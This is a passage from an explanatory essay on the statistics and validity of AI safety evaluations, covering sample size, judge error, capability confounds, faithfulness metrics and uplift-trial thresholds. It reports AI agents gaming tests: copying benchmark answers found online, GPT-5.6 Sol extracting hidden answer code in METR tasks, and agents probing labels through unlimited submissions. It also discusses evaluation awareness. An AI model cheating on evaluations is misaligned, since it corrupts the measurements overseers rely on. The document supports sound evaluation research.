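where *m* is the number of answers per unit and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same unit. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. For the original model ρ is about 0.74 and the design effect about 19, so its 1,000 answers are worth about 53 independent ones.

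Real tests are rarely this extreme. Besides DROP and RACE-H, Miller tried MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Grouping the translations of each problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Sometimes a published result doesn't allow the correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a figure from the model card, or safety documentation, of Anthropic's Claude 2. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 harmful prompts. If prompts are the units, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per response, which matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

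Another way to handle grouped answers is a hierarchical model, a regression that gives each question its own difficulty and estimates how widely the difficulties vary. Keller and colleagues fitted such models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, the hierarchical models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. They also revealed a difference between two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables and one about logical validity, on which the language models averaged about 83%. On the logic set, answers to the same question varied more, and the differences between questions were smaller. More answers per question would therefore improve precision more on that set.

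The extra assumptions can fail. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a simple hierarchical model uses one pooled figure for how much grouped questions have in common. If some groups are highly redundant and others aren't, that figure is an approximation, whereas Miller's clustered standard error still estimates the right quantity directly. The paper suggests comparing the two methods as a check. I expect a poor fit in the invented case, since the scenarios fall into two clumps with nothing in between.

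### Four informative scenarios

The team effectively has even fewer than 40 units. In the 36 ordinary scenarios, the judge marked 24 of 900 answers (2.7%) as lies. It wrongly flags 3% of honest answers, so it would be expected to flag about 27 of 900 answers from a model that never lied, and all 24 may be false alarms. These scenarios are saturated at the bottom of the scale for all three models, so everything the team has learned about its training method comes from scenarios A to D.

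With so few informative units, whether the interval includes zero can depend on how it is calculated. The interval of 6 ± 6.7 points just includes zero. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, has a function that resamples whole groups of answers. Here it would draw 40 scenarios at random from the team's 40, allowing repeats, recompute the improvement, and do this many times. The middle 95% of the results would run from about 0.7 to 12.9 points, which just excludes zero.

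A test that uses only the direction of each change is less favourable to the team. If the training did nothing, each of the four changes would be as likely to be a rise as a fall, and all four would go the same way 2 times in 16. The p-value is therefore 0.125, the smallest this test can give with four scenarios. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that behave badly in general after training on bad examples in one field, had a similar limit. It compared activation patterns from four subject areas with another four by shuffling the labels. Eight patterns can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the study's p-values of 0.015 and 0.009 were at the floor of the test, and it relied on effect sizes instead.

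*GYROval* gives a reason to distrust the more favourable interval. Standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and the usual advice is to have about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

The team claims that a training *method* reduces lying, but it has trained only one model with that method. Another training run with different random starting values might have produced a different result, and the team can't measure how much results vary between runs by testing the same model on more scenarios. To support a claim about the method, the team should train several models and treat each one as a unit.

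### When the count is zero

Many safety tests look for behaviour so rare that the count is zero. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which would mean perfect certainty. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be if a clean result still had a 5% chance of happening. For *n* independent units and a true rate *p*,

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

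because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 units allow a true rate of up to about 1%, and zero in 40 allow about 7%.

The rule works only if the units are counted correctly. If the treated model had told no lies, the team might have divided 3 by 1,000 answers and reported a lying rate below 0.3%. But the units are the 40 scenarios, so the team could conclude only that the model would lie in at most about 7% of similar scenarios under the same procedure.

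Kaur applied the same reasoning to eight published safety tests. If a model fails on none of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, its failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A test needs 299 prompts for a model that fails 1% of the time to have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures, and seven of the eight tests have at least that many. For a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts, a test needs about 30,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight has 2,100.

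Comparing two models takes far more data than bounding the failure rate of one. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a 400-prompt test such as HarmBench has only about a 19% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance requires about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur assumed these failure rates for hypothetical models because few estimates have been published. The calculations also treat prompts as independent, but many tests contain variations on a few templates. This repetition makes a result with no failures more likely at any given failure rate, and therefore less reassuring.

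Kaur rightly applies the same principle to human testers. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start, preferably with a different tester.

### Signal and noise in benchmarks

The largest study of this question for language models, *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), examined 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, but not safety. Developers often train small models on several datasets and use the best-performing dataset to train a large one. This works only if the benchmark ranks the small models in the same order as large models trained on the same datasets. Heineman and colleagues tested whether it does for 25 datasets, using models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with about a billion.

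The signal for each benchmark was the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise was the standard deviation of one model's scores at its last few checkpoints (copies saved near the end of training), also divided by the average. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often the small models gave the right order, accounting for 63% of the variation between benchmarks. Neither quantity predicted this on its own. For a benchmark to be useful, then, the spread of scores between models must be large relative to how much a single model's scores fluctuate.

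The noise in this study comes from training, unlike the sampling error in the invented case. On one science test, a billion-parameter model's scores spanned 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints, although the questions stayed the same. Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models that differed only in their random starting values or in the order of the training data. Benchmarks that varied more between those runs also varied more between checkpoints, so comparing checkpoints indicates how much retraining might change the result and takes less compute than retraining. Error bars that account only for the choice of questions omit this noise.

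More questions did not always help. In MMLU, a large benchmark of school and professional subjects, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios together had a higher ratio than the full test. Scores on those subjects also ranked pairs of datasets correctly 2.6 percentage points more often. Faulty questions are a likely reason. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and half of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

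Changing the metric helped more. Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong. A continuous score like this can show improvement even while the model's answers are still wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that small models mostly fail, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0, and the share of pairs in the right order rose from 46% to 77%. On MBPP, a programming test, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8.

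### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for saturation is to use harder items. If all 40 scenarios in the invented case were as tempting as A to D, with half responding to the training like A and B and half like C and D, the improvement would be 60 ± 10 points, and there would be no need to argue over formulas. But the result would support a narrower claim, because a lying rate from tempting scenarios does not estimate how often the model lies in ordinary use.

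If the team keeps the scenarios in which the original model lied most, some of those lies will have been due to chance, and the rate will probably fall when the model answers again, even without new training. The team should use one set of answers to choose the scenarios and another to measure lying.

If the team wants to keep its mix of tempting and ordinary scenarios, it needs more scenarios. Collecting ten times as many answers to the same 40 scenarios would narrow the interval only from ± 6.7 to ± 6.5. Keeping the total at 1,000 answers per model but spreading them over 200 scenarios, with five answers each, would narrow it to about ± 3.2. Someone would have to write 160 new scenarios that are really different, because light rewordings of the old ones would bring back the grouping problem.

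Miller advises against turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to make it give the same answer every time, unless the researchers want to study the model at low temperature. In his example, the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. Once its answers stop varying, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the noise within questions but triples the variance between them.

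Paired comparison is the cheapest remedy. Both models answer the same scenarios, and the team analyses the 40 differences instead of two separate averages:

$$\text{variance of the difference} = \frac{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)}{n}$$

where *A* and *B* are the two models' scores on a scenario. The covariance is positive when the models find the same scenarios hard, as they usually do. The interval of 6 ± 6.7 already has this benefit. If the team had compared the two averages as though they came from different scenarios, it would have been about 6 ± 10.

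Pairing requires the scores for each scenario, which published reports often leave out, and it helps only in estimating the average effect. The 40 differences are difference scores, like those in the flanker task. If the team wanted to know which scenarios respond best to the training, it would have to check the reliability of those differences separately.

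## Do the scores differ for the intended reason?

High reliability shows that the units really differ, but not that the construct causes the differences, as Borsboom's definition of validity requires. In an AI safety experiment, there are many other possible causes. A more capable model may score better because it understands the questions better. A judge may react to an answer's style rather than its content. The model may recognise that it is taking a test, pick up a pattern in the data that gives away the right answers, or cheat. Each of these can have the same effect every time, so repeating the test won't reveal it.

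Researchers can look for an unintended cause of a score difference by checking what the score correlates with, comparing units that are alike in the suspected cause, varying the suspected cause to see whether the score changes, or reading the transcripts, which are the full records of what a model wrote and did.

### Correlation with capability

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a score should correlate strongly with other measures of the same construct and only weakly with measures of different constructs. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. General capability is the construct most troublesome to separate from safety. If a safety score rises whenever a model gets more capable, a developer can build a larger model and present the result as progress on safety.

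In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how many safety benchmarks have scores that correlate with general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighted so that the combined scores varied as much as possible across models. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings (+1 means the same order, −1 the reverse).

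Scores on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81. The capability score accounts for about 71% of the variance in the 12 tests behind it, so a typical test among them would correlate with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore ranked the models much as another capability test would. Three tests of social bias correlated weakly with capability, between −0.37 and 0.33. On a test of sycophancy (repeating the answer a user prefers), the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse.

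The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across chat models, one measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term varies with accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on one model but consider it highly misleading for comparing different models.

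The correlation alone doesn't show whether a benchmark measures safety. A high correlation could arise because the developers with the most computing power also do the most safety training, in which case the benchmark might measure safety after all. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. For example, a benchmark that returned pure noise would easily pass the discriminant check.

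Correlations across models also depend on which models are in the sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. With seven models, the team thought that those better at R-Judge were worse at avoiding harmful tasks in another test, AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least +0.5 or at most −0.5.

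R-Judge also shows that capability can matter a lot or a little within a single test. The share of safe records that a model labelled safe correlated only 0.16 with MMLU. The average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated 0.71. R-Judge's official metric, F1, correlated 0.76, and it has a worse defect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that labelled everything unsafe would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of records that are unsafe, so

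$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} = 0.69$$

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

### Inside the HarmBench score

The same reasoning applies to the questions within one test. If a single tendency drives the answers to all of them, a model's results on some questions should predict its results on the rest. Stewart and colleagues examined this for HELM Safety, a public Stanford leaderboard that averages scores from five safety benchmarks. Four of the five include prompts that a safe model should refuse. Three of those four were saturated, as noted above. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 0.67.

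The data covered 81 models and 398 prompts. Two language models had graded every response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave the top mark.

Two models can pass different prompts for two reasons. The prompts may draw on different tendencies, or they may draw on one tendency and simply differ in difficulty. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, can separate these explanations. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model *i* passes item *j* is

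$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability (here, its tendency to refuse harmful requests), *b* is the difficulty of the item, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. A three-parameter version adds a floor, below which the chance of a pass never falls. With several dimensions, each model has several values of θ, one for each tendency.

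Stewart and colleagues fitted each version to 80% of the responses, predicted the other 20%, and did this five times with different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the fitted version gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. Predicting the overall pass rate for every response would score about 0.63.

| Version | Log-loss on held-out responses |
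|---|---|
| One dimension, two parameters per item | 0.470 |
| One dimension, with a floor for each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten unnamed dimensions | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three dimensions, by type of prompt | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions, by subject of harm | 0.255 |

The three types are direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The three-dimensional version had a lower log-loss than the best one-dimensional version in all five splits, by 0.060 to 0.067, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The practical gain is modest, because one dimension and the items' own parameters already cut the log-loss from 0.63 to 0.322. The two further dimensions raise the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome from 72% to 77%.

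Much of the gain comes from the copyright prompts. A model's ability on direct requests correlated 0.79 with its ability on requests in a scenario, but only 0.45 with its ability on copyright prompts. Stewart and colleagues convincingly explain that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, not on whether it classifies the request as harmful.

Without the copyright prompts, two dimensions still predicted better than one in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. The team compared against the one-dimensional version without a floor because it is a special case of the two-dimensional version. That version was a weak baseline on the full set, so the gain might shrink against a better one. The case for separating copyright from the other two types is therefore much stronger than the case for separating those two from each other. Stewart and colleagues claim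 that one dimension is too few, but they don't claim to know how many there are.

### Comparing like with like

If a suspected cause differs between units, researchers can limit the comparison to units in which it is the same. Stewart and colleagues did this with models from different developers. If HarmBench measures only the tendency to refuse, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given prompt. If they aren't, that prompt shows differential item functioning.

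The procedure sorts models into three bands of estimated ability and compares the two developers' pass rates within each band. The team set the threshold by simulating 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference and choosing a value that the most extreme item exceeded in only 5% of them. Thirteen of the 398 items crossed this threshold. A group can do much better overall without any item crossing it. For example, models that users can reach only through their developer passed 78% of prompts and models with downloadable weights passed 51%, but no item crossed the threshold when the team compared models of similar ability.

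When the team estimated ability separately for each type of prompt, the number of items fell from 13 to one. The single score may have made models look equal when they were strong on different types of prompt. But the drop could also have come from the method, because the new ability estimates were calculated from the same items being tested. A real difference between developers on, say, copyright would have gone into the estimates and disappeared from the comparison. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and don't conclude that the developers are alike.

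They also note that only 21 of the models came from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and that models from one company share so much of their training that they aren't independent. They add that the two judges may be biased and that a less strict definition of a pass might have given different results. The team did not test whether a tendency to refuse *causes* the scores, as Borsboom's definition requires, because it had already found that no single tendency accounts for them.

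Researchers can also control for capability statistically. In AgentHarm, agents get harmful tasks with several steps, and the score depends on how much of each task they complete, so a model that tries and fails may look safe. Wang and colleagues measured models' knowledge with MMLU and a graduate-level science test, then removed the part of the AgentHarm ranking that knowledge could predict. They did the same for a ranking by resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to talk a model out of refusing. What remained of the two rankings still correlated at 0.72, so differences in knowledge don't explain the agreement. However, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and the knowledge tests don't measure skill with tools. AgentHarm and the jailbreak ranking also both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result doesn't extend to safety in general.

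### Chain-of-thought faithfulness and accuracy

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers want to supervise models by reading it, but this helps only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it produces the answer. Measures of faithfulness have repeatedly tracked accuracy instead.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring faithfulness by asking a model each question with and without a chain of thought. If the answer stays the same, the model apparently didn't need the reasoning, so the reasoning counts as unfaithful. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, noticed that weak models often repeat an answer because they favour a particular letter. They corrected for this by dividing the measure by how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the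 options. Accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the original measure and 74% in the corrected one.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. A model that is right 90% of the time both with and without a chain of thought must give the same answer in both conditions on at least 80% of the questions, so it will score as largely unfaithful on this measure however it reasons.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found a related problem in measures that score single answers. It used *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of chains of thought that human annotators labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They labelled 45% of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers. A detector of unfaithfulness can therefore score well just by flagging wrong answers.

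Angdembay and colleagues compared detectors by the probability that each would give an unfaithful chain a higher score than a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. Simply flagging chains with wrong answers scored 0.70, and none of the purpose-built metrics did better. The best of them removes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes, assuming that a large change indicates faithful reasoning. It scored 0.35 when used as intended and reached 0.65 only when the team reversed its scores. The team suggests that a model that has really solved a problem can often work out the answer again with a step missing, so its faithful reasoning appears dispensable.

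They then analyzed right and wrong answers separately, so that a metric could not score well just by detecting whether the answer was correct. Among right answers, three metrics still scored between 0.63 and 0.67, two of them in the opposite direction from the one intended. Among wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance, although the data can't rule out a small effect. A language model that judged the chains did better in both groups, scoring 0.83 for right answers and 0.68 for wrong ones. It evidently detects something besides errors, but it works less well on wrong answers, which account for 69% of the unfaithful chains.

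Faithfulness is still distinct from accuracy. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, datasets with higher accuracy did not always have more faithful reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that faithfulness metrics capture different facets of faithfulness and are not interchangeable. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a metric that clearly separated two models but ranked them in the wrong order, judged by an outside criterion. A team that reports a gain in faithfulness should therefore name the metric and give the result separately for right and wrong answers.

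### Changing the suspected cause

Matching works only for causes that researchers have recorded. A more direct method is to change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) measures how much shortcuts inflate scores by subtracting the score agents get by the intended route from the score they get with a shortcut open. In five cases the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one benchmark, an empty submission got full marks. On a set of science questions, scores fell by 0.447 when the agents lost access to a source that contained the answers. The five cases were limited to those where the auditors had already confirmed a shortcut and had a fair estimate of the intended-route score, so they show how large the inflation can be but not how common it is.

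Style is easy to change on purpose, so its effect on scores can be tested directly. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their automatic judges with some edits that made an answer worse and others that reworded, reordered or restyled it without affecting its quality. Sensitivity is the share of worsened answers whose score fell. Stability is 1 minus the average absolute change in score after the edits that preserved quality. A judge needs both, because one that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly stable but would never detect a worse answer.

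In the invented case, the team could rewrite the original model's lies in the treated model's style and check whether the judge still catches 90% of them. If it catches far fewer, some of the improvement may come from the change in style rather than from less lying.

Recognition of the test takes more work to check, because a model may notice that it is being tested and behave no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats detection, behaviour and controllability as separate questions and finds that the answers can differ substantially. One of its methods is activation steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken the signal that it is under evaluation. Researchers therefore have to show both that a model can tell tests from real use and that its behaviour changes when it does.

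Suppose scenarios C and D in the invented case use placeholder names such as "Company X", while A and B use realistic ones. The treated model told one lie in each of C and D, but 17 in each of A and B. The team could swap the names and ask all three models again.

1. It puts realistic names into C and D. If recognition was keeping the treated model honest, its lies there should rise.
2. It puts placeholders into A and B. On the same hypothesis, its lies there should fall.
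3. It checks that the original and reference models lie as often as before. If they don't, the new names have changed the temptation as well.

If the treated model then told 17 lies in C and 17 in D, its total with realistic names throughout would be 92 instead of 60. The share of the gap closed would fall from 0.75 to (12 − 9.2)/(12 − 4) = 0.35, so more than half of the apparent gain would depend on the placeholders.

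The artificial cause must resemble the natural one. Angdembay and colleagues produced unfaithful reasoning in two ways. They told some models to choose an answer before justifying it, and they gave others a hint that changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning. They trained probes on the models' activations to recognise each kind. Probes trained on the instructed examples failed to recognise the unfaithful reasoning that human annotators had identified, while probes trained on the hinted examples succeeded with some models. A detector that passes a test on instructed lies may also miss the lies a model tells unprompted.

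### Reading the transcripts

All these methods require somebody to have thought of the cause, but reading transcripts can reveal causes that nobody suspected. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that were supposed to answer questions by research. They found the benchmark's dataset in a public repository, noted in their reasoning that it was a test for AI systems, and copied the answers. Scores can also be too low because the software around a model limits what it can do. The same paper cites an analysis in which better software raised frontier models' results on a programming benchmark by as much as 20%.

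Scores may differ because of a mistake by the researchers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) excluded an agent from its analysis because the agent's worked examples included real test questions. The agent came from one benchmark's official code, and the problem was discovered only after the agent's evaluation was finished.

Researchers increasingly use language models to search transcripts because nobody can read thousands of long ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) mentions a benchmark whose automatic judge raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents. Such a judge makes errors, so a person should check what it flags.

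#### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Researchers who detect cheating may still not know what the score should have been. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

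| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

How Sol compares with other models also depends on the choice of rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

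Each rule measures ability poorly. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, because the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR rightly declined to treat any of the three figures as robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

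#### The automated weak-to-strong study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) is the technical account of an experiment in which scores differed for several unintended reasons. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student four billion. In the main task, the student had to decide which of two chat responses people would prefer. Nine copies of Claude worked on the problem without ever seeing the correct labels. They could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the share of the performance gap they had recovered. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97% of the gap. Two human researchers had tuned four earlier methods and recovered at most 23%.

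The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On the coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups contained more correct solutions. They also wrote and ran tests for the code, which gave them labels without the teacher or the student.

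These shortcuts don't explain the 0.97, because they were in the mathematics and coding data. Wen and colleagues had chosen the chat data for the search because it was harder to exploit in this way. Agents also used two tricks that work on any subject. In an extreme case, an agent trained models by the same method with many random seeds (the starting values for training), kept the best model, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label for that example. Because submissions were unlimited, agents could in effect train on the test set, and the best of many scores on such a set tends to be too high.

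None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. Limiting submissions, a standard defence, helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on data from a different source, another standard defence, didn't expose the label shortcuts, because they worked on that data too.

Better evidence comes from tasks the agents hadn't worked on. Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method beat the human baseline on both, while the other did so only on mathematics. The trial at production scale used a third method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data. That method improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, because they used only its one-token choice between two responses. The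 trial is therefore a poor guide to how the 0.97 method would do at that scale.

### Ranking with a mixed score

One reply to much of this is that a score can be useful even if it measures more than one thing. Stewart and colleagues grant that a composite score can still rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. A buyer who wants a model that is reasonably good at everything may not care how many tendencies the score averages.

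The reply works when one model is at least as good as another on every component, because no choice of weights can then reverse their order. In Wang and colleagues' results, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini ranks above Gemini 2.5 Flash under any weighting. It scored 0.97 to Gemini's 0.92 for recognising safe records in R-Judge, 0.87 to 0.71 for resisting instructions that attackers had planted in its data, and 0.77 to 0.62 for safety on AgentHarm.

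Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o are a harder case. Llama scored 0.04, 0.32 and 0.89 on the same three measures, and GPT-4o scored 0.72, 0.90 and 0.47. With equal weights, GPT-4o is well ahead. If AgentHarm gets more than 60% of the weight and the other two measures split the rest equally, Llama ranks first. A company that worries mainly about harmful tasks should rank these models differently from one that worries mainly about planted instructions, so no single average can give both companies the right ranking.

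## Can the reference points be reached?

Even a score that differs between models for the right reason means little until researchers compare it with something. They use four kinds of reference point. The floor and the ceiling are the lowest and highest scores the set-up allows. A baseline is a score measured for comparison, such as that of the original model or of people working without AI. A threshold is a value researchers choose in advance, so that crossing it changes what they conclude or do.

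Some possible result must be able to reach each reference point. If no result can reach an alarm threshold, staying below it is not evidence that a model is safe, because any model would stay below it, however dangerous. If every current model is already past the threshold, crossing it is uninformative too.

To check whether the reference points can be reached, researchers work out the best and worst scores that the tasks, the judge and the formula allow, and see whether every threshold falls between them. The ends of the printed scale are only a first estimate of these scores. On the airline tasks that Caban described, for example, agents that did nothing scored 38%, so that was the working floor. The range of a ratio or a difference also depends on the baseline, which researchers often don't know until the experiment is over. They should calculate the range for several plausible baselines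 beforehand, and again with the real one afterwards.

### The Claude Opus 4 uplift trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contains thresholds that seem to fail this check. The thresholds are for an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

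The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic would consider the additional risk significant at an uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, and the risk acceptable at an uplift of 2.8 times or less.

If scores cannot exceed 100%, no group could have reached either of the upper reference points. An uplift of 5 times the 25% baseline would require a score of 125%. Raw uplift most naturally means the rise in score, so a raw uplift of 80 points would require a score of 105%. A group that wrote perfect plans would have had an uplift of only 4 times and a rise of 75 points.

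A few weeks after the card came out, Ho and Berg asked whether the threshold implied a score of 125%. They allowed that this could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, since Anthropic does not state the range in the card. They also suggested that raw uplift might be the rise divided by the assisted group's score, though they found this definition less natural. By that definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to an uplift of 5 times, because 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and is equally out of reach.

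| Measure | Claude Opus 4 | Perfect plans | Bar for significant added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted score ÷ control score | 2.53 | 4 | 5 |
| Assisted score − control score | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| The same rise ÷ assisted score | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

With a control score of *c*, the largest possible ratio is 1/*c* and the largest possible rise is 1 − *c*. Both bars therefore require a control score of 20% or less, and at exactly 20% only a perfect plan would meet them. Perhaps Anthropic expected a control score of about 20%. If so, a control group that scored five points higher was enough to make both bars impossible to meet.

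The lower bar was reachable, since 2.8 times 25% is 70%. Opus 4 fell short of it at 2.53, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the higher risk level and released the model under stricter safeguards. (Whether groups this small are enough to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8 is a separate problem.) So the unreachable bars did no harm here. They could have done harm at a company that waited for a model to reach them before acting, because even perfect plans would have scored between 2.8 and 5.

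Six months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 included no such trial among its tests for that risk level. It did include a harder trial for the next level, in which PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for a difficult task in virology. Anthropic registered two thresholds in advance, an uplift of more than 2 times or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the assisted group. The experts with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668, an uplift of 1.97 times, and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

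These bars pass the check if 1 is the top score. The figures imply a control score of about 0.34, so a perfect protocol would have given an uplift of about 2.9 times, and the bar of 2 required a score of about 0.68. But the range of the ratio depends on the control group's score. In an earlier run with Opus 4, participants had two days instead of four, and the control group scored about 0.27, which would have allowed an uplift of up to 3.7 times. Giving everybody more time lowered the highest possible uplift without any change in the model. The bar for critical failures avoids this problem because its range is 0 to 18 regardless of the control group's results.

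### The range that judge error leaves

A judge that makes mistakes narrows the range at both ends. Let *t* be the true rate of lying, *d* the detection rate (the share of lies that the judge catches) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags). The judge flags *d* of the lies and *f* of everything else, so on average

$$\text{observed rate} = d\,t + f(1 - t) = f + (d - f)\,t$$

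The observed lying rate is *f* for a model that never lies and *d* for a model that always lies. In the invented case, *f* is 3% and *d* is 90%. If the team had promised to bring the observed rate below 2%, a perfectly honest model would usually have failed.

These error rates are realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review items were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. At these error rates, the share of pairs it labels similar can only range from about 3%, when no pairs are similar, to about 87%, when all are.

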